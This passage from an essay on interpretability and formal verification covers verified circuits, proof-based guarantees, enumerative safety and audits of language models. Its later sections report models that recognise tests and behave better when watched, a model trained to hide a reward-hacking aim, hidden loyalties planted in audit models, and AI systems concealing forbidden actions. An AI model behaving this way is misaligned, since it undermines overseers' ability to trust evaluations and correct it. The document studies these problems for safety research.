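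Random tests would give a false sense of safety here. Suppose r has 768 coordinates and the differences in weights all have size w. The worst change lowers the margin by 768we, but changing each coordinate by a random amount between −e and e shifts the margin with a standard deviation of only 16we. The worst case is 48 standard deviations away, so random sampling would practically never come near it.

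### A circuit rebuilt so that it could be verified

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, combines exhaustive testing with this linear argument. The task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Let D be the declared set of prompts, P a short program that gives the right answer, and C a circuit with edges E. Let d(C, x) be the circuit's choice between the two marks on prompt x. Somani checks four properties:

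| Property | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Equivalence: the circuit always agrees with the program | ∀x ∈ D: d(C, x) = P(x) |
| Invariance: irrelevant differences between prompts don't affect the choice | ∀x, x′ ∈ D: R(x, x′) → d(C, x) = d(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity: every edge matters on some prompt | ∀k ∈ E ∃x ∈ D: d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖{k}, x) |
| Robustness: small changes to the final stream don't affect the choice | ∀x ∈ D ∀η of size at most e: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) |

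R(x, x′) means that the prompts x and x′ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, r(x) is the circuit's final residual stream, and G turns that stream into a choice. Invariance follows from equivalence if the program gives related prompts the same answer, so the first two rows are not really independent results.

Somani first verified all four properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters, for quotation marks and for a related task, closing square or curly brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. But when Somani retrained the model, the verifier returned "unknown" for robustness on both tasks, because half of the inputs lay close to a point where the model's normalisation step switches from one linear formula to another, and the proof method couldn't handle the switch. A failed proof is not a counterexample, and no change that reversed a decision was found. Removing the normalisation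 was enough to make the proof work.

Somani first searched a model the size of GPT-2 small for circuits that training had already produced. A 17-edge quotation circuit was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and the one error refutes the claim that it is always right. For brackets, one circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right and a later one 255 of 256. A third got all 512 of another new set right, but only by including all 144 attention heads. Both tasks require finding the opening character and copying its type, so the difference probably comes from how this model learned them, not from how hard they are.

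Since the search had not produced a small circuit that was exactly right, Somani built one:

1. Take a GPT-2-sized model whose attention and activation functions are relatively easy to analyse, and remove all 25 of its normalisation steps. This raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087.
2. In two attention heads, replace the learned rule for where to attend with a short program based on the identities and positions of the tokens.
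3. Retrain only the parts of those heads that read from and write to the residual stream, and freeze everything else.

The final circuit is a chain of three edges, from the token embedding to the first MLP, then to one of the program heads, then to the scores for the two marks. It gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain. The robustness proof covers changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of the final stream, and even the least robust prompt had a radius of 0.01515. The whole check took 67 seconds.

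Each of the three edges had 640 witnesses. This is weaker evidence for edge necessity than it sounds, because we would expect that number from a chain. If we cut a chain anywhere, its output no longer depends on the prompt, so it gives the same answer every time. Each mark is correct on half of the 1,280 prompts, so that answer is wrong on 640 of them.

The robustness result covers infinitely many changes to the stream just before the output, but it does not cover changes to the text. Replacing a word could move the final stream much further than 0.015. The proof also applies to a version of the circuit that calculates with exact fractions, whereas a real computer rounds. Somani compared the exact and rounded versions and found that their scores differed by at most about 0.00000001.

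More importantly, the verified circuit belongs to a rebuilt model. Somani doesn't claim that the original model's attention worked this way, or that the circuit is right outside the 1,280 prompts. A solver found a short artificial input on which the claim fails. The rebuilt model also has another way to close quotations. With both program heads switched off, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, the same number as before the retraining. The proof combines a "some" claim about the model, that this circuit can do the task, with an "every" claim about a list of prompts.

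### Between an attack and a certificate

Listing prompts doesn't work for a claim about every harmless rewording of a sentence, because there are too many rewordings. Ladner and Althoff instead draw a box around the activations that a sample of rewordings produces, and try to prove claims about every point in the box. They reworded sentences from Wikipedia by replacing one word with a synonym, by replacing all the content words before a chosen word, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.

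They attacked the dictionaries first. An optimiser searched each box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active latents. The table shows the overlap between the old and new lists at the worst layer, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. Overlap is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so keeping 10 of the 20 gives 10/30, or 0.33.

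| Model | Tool | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.12 |

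A point in the box may not be the activation of any actual sentence. The low overlaps, including the 0.27 for GPT-2 mentioned near the beginning, are therefore counterexamples to claims about the whole box, but not necessarily to claims about rewordings. The box can also be too small to contain a rewording that nobody sampled.

A stable top 20 is no use if the dictionary doesn't match the model. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme example of a dictionary that always has the same latents active, whatever the model is doing. It would pass every test of stability. They therefore also define how closely a dictionary has to match. For a box H and a tolerance δ, a sparse autoencoder qualifies if

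∀h ∈ H: every coordinate of h − SAE(h) is between −δ and δ.

For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the MLP's. Ladner and Althoff call a dictionary faithful if it meets this condition for a sufficiently small δ, but don't specify how small.

The largest error that an attack finds is a lower limit on the true worst error, and the smallest δ that a verifier can prove is an upper limit. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven limit for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1. Both limits rose in later layers, so weakness in the proof method is not the only reason for the poor results there.

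Including the worst-case error in the training goal reduced the proven limit by about 90% for a dictionary at layer 6 of GPT-2. But the median limit was still around 50, while the boxes typically extended only 0.7 from the original activation in their widest direction. A limit this large doesn't guarantee that the dictionary closely matches the model.

The proof about the top 20 uses the same calculation as the example with quotation marks. Before the cutoff, each latent's value is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, so we can calculate its exact minimum and maximum within the box. A latent is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its minimum. At layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 met this condition.

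The other 17 or 18 may also always survive, even though the proof doesn't cover them. Suppose latent A ranges from 5 to 7 and latent B is always 1 less than A, so B ranges from 4 to 6. B can never overtake A, but we can't prove this by comparing the ranges, because B's highest value is above A's lowest. The true number of latents that always survive is at least the number the proof guarantees and at most the number that survive the attack.

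A perfect dictionary's top 20 should change when the model's computation changes. GPT-2's prediction changes on 21% of the rewordings that replace one word with a synonym, so even a perfect dictionary might not keep the same top 20 after a rewording.

Certificates for attention heads have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues studied two heads in GPT-2's names circuit, 0.1 and 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had classed as detecting repeated names. For each of 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that no small change to the model's input vectors would change which token received the most attention. For changes of up to 0.0005 in each coordinate, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1. For changes of up to 0.002, they succeeded on none for either head.

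They claim that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal this difference. That seems too strong, since head 0.10 had behaved as its class predicts on all 60 unchanged sentences and head 0.1 on only 36. The domain is also tiny. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token substitution, so a proof about such a region covers infinitely many input vectors but no different text.

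Knowing how a network is built can tighten a certificate. Suppose a head divides its attention among three tokens, and their weights must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Attention weights always add up to 1, and the three lowest values already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token gets the most attention. Without the constraint that the weights add up to 1, the ranges would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

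Certificates again become looser with depth. In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues could prove stability in 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which an attack found no counterexample. In the second layer, they could prove it in only 47.9% of cases, while the attack found no counterexample in 78.1%. For layers beyond the first, the method also estimates some of its errors by sampling and adds a safety margin, so these "proofs" still depend partly on tests.

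### Circuits that match throughout a region

Circuits often fail verification when they are checked only after being found, so Hadad and colleagues make proof part of the search. They start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They keep a removal only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a region around some reference images. The verifier compares the two by treating them as one larger network with a shared input.

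They ran the same search with sampled inputs instead of proofs, then checked how many of the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region. The circuits found using proofs all match it by construction.

| Images | Sampled circuits that match | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
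| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with a guarantee usually had only a few more components than the sampled circuits, which had left out parts that mattered for inputs nobody had sampled. Finding the guaranteed circuits took much longer, since each sampled search took less than a second. The networks were small image networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

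A related proof lets the removed components take any activations they could have on inputs in a chosen region, instead of setting them to zero or to their averages. Circuits found with zero or average ablation met this stricter standard only 33–63% of the time.

Combining the two guarantees can also provide a small sufficient set for minimality. Suppose that adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Then testing the removal of each component by itself is enough to show that no group of components is unnecessary:

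1. Suppose that removing some group leaves a faithful circuit.
2. Put back all but one member of the group. The circuit must still be faithful.
3. But this is the original circuit with a single component removed, and the tests showed that every such circuit is unfaithful.

For a circuit with 20 components, 20 tests thus settle 1,048,575 possible removals. The assumption fails for the XOR circuit in the previous section, where y alone is faithful but adding one copy of x makes the circuit unfaithful.

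Hadad and colleagues prove that the assumption holds under three conditions: a circuit is required to satisfy both guarantees, the region for ablations includes the region for inputs, and any activations possible in one part of the network can occur alongside any possible in another. The last condition is hard to meet because the parts of a real network respond to the same input. To meet it, a researcher may have to include combinations of activations that never occur, and a circuit that fails only on those would then count as unfaithful.

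### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

Understanding how a network works should reduce the calculation needed to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. The models were trained to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

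The researchers worked out that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They then used more or less of this knowledge to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of inputs:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
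| Use the explanation to avoid most of those combinations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating large and small effects | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof depends on a sufficient set. Attention takes a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst item in it. So to show that a model is right on the sequence 9, 50, 23, 31, the proof only needs to check related sequences that contain the largest number (50), the last number (31) and at most one other number from the original. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers. By checking only these combinations and reusing some intermediate results, the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input.

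The second proof also gives a weaker guarantee than running every input. On average, it fails to prove the model right on about 787,000 inputs, but running every input shows that the model gets only about 13,000 of them wrong.

The shortest proofs lose even more because they use the worst case for each part of the model separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts it, where y is between −1 and 1. The total is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −2. The last two rows of the table show how much it can help to understand the model. Some parts of the model vary a lot with one number and hardly at all with another, and a proof that treats these effects separately guarantees twice the accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

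Small errors are harder to deal with when they have no known pattern. Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices in the attention calculation. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They identify this as a central problem for the approach. Their models had a single layer, and I expect the problem to be much worse in deep models.

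*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should lead to a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. This seems useful, although a true explanation could get a poor grade because nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

Errors also accumulate when researchers explain a network as a sequence of steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms for an explanation in the form of a program, with each step matched to a part of the network:

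- Each step, given the network's own intermediate result, should produce the network's next one.
- All the steps up to any point, run from the original input, should produce the network's result at that point.
- Replacing one part of the network with its matching step should leave the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to any point with the matching steps should leave it unchanged too.

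Checking steps individually isn't enough. If a program has 20 steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step looks fairly accurate, but the program makes a mistake on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In their explanation, the first layer identifies the clauses and the second tries different ways of making the variables true or false. They checked every step of this explanation on a sample of formulas. The axioms require the explanation to agree with the model only with high probability, because they consider agreement on every input much too strict in practice. The resulting claim therefore covers every step, but only for most inputs.

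### Deciding what to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of what should be true. Somani could write a program that gives the right answer for quotation marks, and "the largest of four numbers" is already exact. Nobody has a program that decides whether an answer is harmless, so a verifier can't yet check "every feature is harmless". Researchers can prove a substitute, such as "no latent in this file raises the danger score above 1.2", but then someone has to show that the score captures the harms that matter.

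The domain can be just as hard to specify. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove that the answer stays the same in a small region around each training image. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that for handwritten digits these regions covered 0% of the test images. An ordinary new image can be further from the nearest training image than an altered image that fools the network, so the regions can't be made large enough to include the new image.

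They tried defining the domain by the network's own neurons instead. For each digit, they listed the neurons that were active on nearly all its training images and those that were inactive on nearly all of them. They then proved that the network classifies every input that fits a digit's pattern as that digit. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of test images, which made this domain much more useful than the small regions, though harder to picture. But one test image labelled 7 fitted the verified pattern for 1. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the network will answer 1.

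## Claims that something is nowhere in the model

Some of the most important safety claims are about a whole model, such as "nothing in this model is working to deceive its users". Nobody can yet define "harmless" exactly enough for a verifier, but in 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed another way to support such claims. If researchers could list every feature of a network, they could check each one. The list would amount to "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". People often call this strategy enumerative safety.

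A full list of what is in a model is appealing partly because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of, whereas a search for signs of deception will at best find deception.

Elhage and colleagues didn't want to claim that a safe model has no deception feature at all. A model needs one to follow a detective novel or recognise a scam, so that claim would be false of most capable models, including harmless ones. They suggested something like this instead:

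∀f (f is a deception feature → f takes no part in circuits X, Y and Z)

Suppose circuit X produces the model's reports about its own work, and the claim is that no deception feature takes part in X. A deception feature could be active whenever the model reads about a liar, and the claim would still be true as long as X didn't use it. A deception feature in X would refute the claim, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the model is dishonest, because X could be using the feature to find and remove false sentences in a draft. A useful version of the claim therefore has to specify what the feature does in the circuit, as well as whether it is there.

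Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, connected the proposal to claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, but a "never" claim must hold for every input, however unfamiliar. Olah hoped that researchers could check a complete, finite set of features instead of every input. He called this idea vague and highly speculative, and it depends on solving superposition and handling the size of large models. Perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, which would make the claim easier to establish, but Olah conceded that it was very unclear how to define them.

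### Three premises about the list

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The list contains every feature of the model.
2. Researchers correctly understand every feature on the list.
3. If the model were disposed to do a certain kind of harm, this would show in a listed feature or in a connection between listed features.
4. Researchers have checked the features and their connections and found no such harm.
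5. So the model is not disposed to do that kind of harm.

The argument is valid, and the fourth premise is a matter of doing the work. The other three are much harder to establish.

Today's dictionaries fail the first premise because they leave out concepts the model has learned and part of what affects its answers. Some of these failures can be detected. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone with the full list of feature directions could, with high probability, convert a network's activations into those of a larger network where every feature has its own neuron. A dictionary that can't rebuild the activations is therefore incomplete. But a dictionary that rebuilds them perfectly may be incomplete too. The dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes could rebuild every activation without listing "blue" or "square".

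In practice the error is never zero, and it is hard to know how much to tolerate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team found designs with lower error, but couldn't work out how lower error related to how useful a dictionary was.

A defender of enumerative safety could try to change the network instead of the dictionary. Elhage and colleagues report that a simple penalty on hidden activations removes superposition from toy models. The same penalty would probably make a language model much worse, because language models represent people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and overlapping directions make room for such rare features. The loss in performance might be smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many blocks of neurons but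 uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so it needs superposition less.

If Cammarata is right that neurons are already the right units, none of this is necessary, because the model's files already contain a complete list of the MLPs' parts. This is the best available reply on the first premise, but it makes the second harder to establish, since some neurons remain unexplained.

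The second premise is hard to establish because people can't check a list of many millions of features by hand. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as the neurons in some language models that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. Researchers could then learn one rule instead of thousands of separate facts. But "every member of this family follows the rule" is another "every" claim, and a member that breaks the rule may be what researchers need to find in a safety check.

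Researchers could also leave the checking to other AI models. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but worries about whether the auditing model can be trusted. It might also fail in the same cases as other safety methods that rely on AI.

Another difficulty is that people who search for a particular concept tend to find it. Olah's example is an image model that has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the previous layer. A linear probe trained on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well. A probe for deception might likewise detect a mixture of secrecy, persuasion and false statements. A negative result from that probe would be weak evidence against a kind of deception that lacks one of these elements.

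Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata, whose answer is to explain the whole network first and then look for deception. Cammarata expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure than the word "deception" suggests. He also thinks that understanding everything may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about, because explanations constrain each other. This constraint is less reassuring for a rare neuron whose effects resemble something innocent, because its neighbours might fit the innocent explanation too.

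The third premise drew the sharpest criticism from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie argues that a feature isn't good or bad in itself. A unit that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a weapon or to a system that warns people about weapons. Segerie compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. Some of a system's thinking can also happen outside the network. For instance, an AI agent might write a plan to a file and read it back later, and a list of the network's features would not include that file.

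The point about guns works against a search for dangerous features, but not against the version with circuits, which already allows a harmless model to represent harmful things. The comparison with atoms is harder to answer. Chemists can work out many properties of a molecule, including why it is dangerous, but they need to know the bonds as well as the atoms. Researchers often don't know the equivalent connections between features in a language model. When Anthropic's researchers traced these connections on individual prompts in 2025, they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a complete map of connections wouldn't solve the problem of harm that appears only when many harmless features are active together. People can read the file, but then they have to make a claim about the whole system, not just the network.

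### Evidence without a guarantee

Nanda reached a similar conclusion about guarantees in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to show that they hadn't missed anything, which would take a nearly complete understanding of the model. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests will provide a guarantee either. He argues that interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence among several because it can fail in different ways from other methods.

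In an interview with Rob Wiblin that July, Nanda said, as a rough idea, that it would be useful to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time. The protection this would give depends on which concepts are in the missing 10%. If a tool can pick up a harmful concept and has an independent 10% chance of missing it each time, the chance of missing it on all of three occasions is one in a thousand. If the tool can't pick up the concept at all, watching for longer doesn't help. Nanda, as quoted on the discussion forum Tildes, can't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees.

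Nanda and colleagues give an example of what partial understanding can do. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations. This partly suppressed the awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

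The tests had seemed to support a "no" claim, that the model doesn't misbehave in situations like these. Finding one direction undermined that claim without requiring a list of the model's other features. The 8% is harder to interpret, because the subtraction only partly worked and may have affected the model in other ways.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that puts activations into words. It starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation in text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method needs no dictionary, so nobody has to choose the number of latents.

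Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's activations in words to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one test gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model declined on ethical grounds and didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected this kind of awareness more than 5% of the time. In most of them, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

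The descriptions might be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description's accuracy directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so accurate reconstruction serves as a substitute. But a false detail might not harm the reconstruction, and might even improve it if both copies had learned to use the detail as a private code. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that the describing model can make up the thoughts people want to monitor, and that people can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

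Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Those methods can check what the tool reports. But if it doesn't report deception, there is no finding to confirm, and we need to know how often it reports deception when deception is present.

### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can find out how often a search succeeds by hiding something in a model themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high grades from reward models, which automatically grade a language model's answers during training, even where those grades were mistaken.

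The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 flaws in such graders, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that this training had left out. They also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

The teams didn't know the model's aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, one within 90 minutes. These teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

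We can't tell from this comparison how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. The data included documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. A fifth team with the weights but not the data would have helped separate the effects of the two.

Later experiments use AI agents as auditors, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that examine a model from the outside, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts.

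Some tools did well when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results. A search can fail because the tool doesn't show the evidence or because the auditor doesn't recognise it. If a tool shows evidence of a hidden behaviour 80% of the time and the auditor recognises that evidence half the time, the detection rate is 40%. Measuring only the tool would give a rate of 80%, which would make a failed search look like stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent than it is.

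The agent also found behaviours more easily when the model had learned them from documents describing them than from examples of the behaviour itself. Training a model more thoroughly not to confess made the search even harder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a similar task, in which an agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. Testing agents without the data is closer to the problem of an unintended trait, whose source could be anywhere in a vast amount of training data. It also avoids the main uncertainty about the 2025 experiment, because the agents couldn't find documents that described the trait.

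### How much a failed search proves

Once we know a method's detection rate, we can calculate how much a failed search should change our minds. Let p be the probability that a model has a certain harmful trait before the search, d the probability that the search finds the trait if it is there, and f the probability of a false alarm if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the trait is there after a search that found nothing is

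p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose that p is 20% and the search never gives false alarms, so f is zero. With a detection rate of 75%, the result is

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. Other detection rates give these results:

| Detection rate | Probability of the trait after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 1.6% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
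| 99% | 0.2% |

If ten neurons in GPT-2 XL were harmful, a random sample of 500 would have a 1.6% chance of including at least one of them. Finding no harmful neurons in that sample is therefore very weak evidence that the model has none. Even if the chance were 99%, a failed search would not prove that they are absent.

False alarms also weaken the evidence from a clean result, because they make clean results less common among harmless models. If a method detects a harmful trait 75% of the time but also reports one in half of all harmless models, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the trait only from 20% to 11.1%. Measuring false alarms requires testing models without a planted trait, but all four teams in the 2025 experiment examined a model that had one.

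The true detection rate could be well below 100% even though three teams out of three succeeded. If it were only 37%, three successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. All three teams also looked for the same aim in the same model, so their results are evidence about how often a capable team finds that particular aim, and cover only one trait. To estimate how often a method finds hidden traits in general, we need many different traits, and providing them is the main advantage of a collection like *AuditBench*.

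### Planted and natural traits

Even a rate measured on many planted traits may not apply to traits that nobody planted. Researchers describe a trait before planting it, so people can name it and think to look for it, whereas a natural trait may not fit any familiar category. Planting a trait usually takes a short, narrow round of training, which may leave unusually clear traces. Auditors may also be able to compare the trained model with the original, as Shone and Dunlap did with neurons. Auditors in an experiment may expect to find something, and so may search longer than those checking a real model.

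Another reason for caution is that models can recognise tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and less often when they added them. A method that works by provoking misbehaviour could therefore detect planted traits often in models that don't notice tests and much less often in models that do. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% seems to be an example.

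Natural flaws could instead be easier to find than planted ones, because researchers often train models with planted flaws not to admit to them. A model with a natural flaw may not have had this training, so it might reveal the flaw as soon as somebody asks the right question.

We can include this uncertainty in the calculation by assuming that the method is equally likely to find 75% of natural traits or none of them. The average detection rate is then 37.5%, and a failed search lowers the probability that the trait is present from 20% to 13.5%, instead of to 5.9%.

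A second failed search, with errors independent of the first, would lower the probability that the trait is present to 11.7%. No number of repetitions could bring it below 11.1%, because the method may be unable to find the trait. A failed search by a different method, one that misses traits for different reasons, can lower it further. So can better evidence that the original method works on natural traits, for instance from applying it to models whose unintended faults researchers discovered in some other way.

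### What the laboratories now aim for

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of understanding a whole model. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that nearly complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, and that the useful results so far have come from a very incomplete understanding of models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

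The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few latents would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. Using latents to make models forget things also worked poorly, though dictionaries did help uncover things nobody expected. The team learned far more from such tests than from its months of measuring reconstruction error.

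The announcement doesn't call for everyone to abandon the more ambitious approach or rule out that it would succeed with enough time. One commenter worried that people who pick projects for their expected usefulness will miss scientific breakthroughs, which nobody can plan in advance, and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since small improvements can reduce risk without ever justifying a claim that a model has no harmful feature.

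Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote enumerative safety, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by taking them apart into interpretable components. It has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, and now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

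One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers want to know why.

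Investigating such an incident is logically easier than enumerative safety. Investigators need to find out what some part of the model was doing on a known occasion, and a single well-tested finding can answer much of that question. Monitoring is harder because a monitor has to detect problems on whatever inputs come next. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
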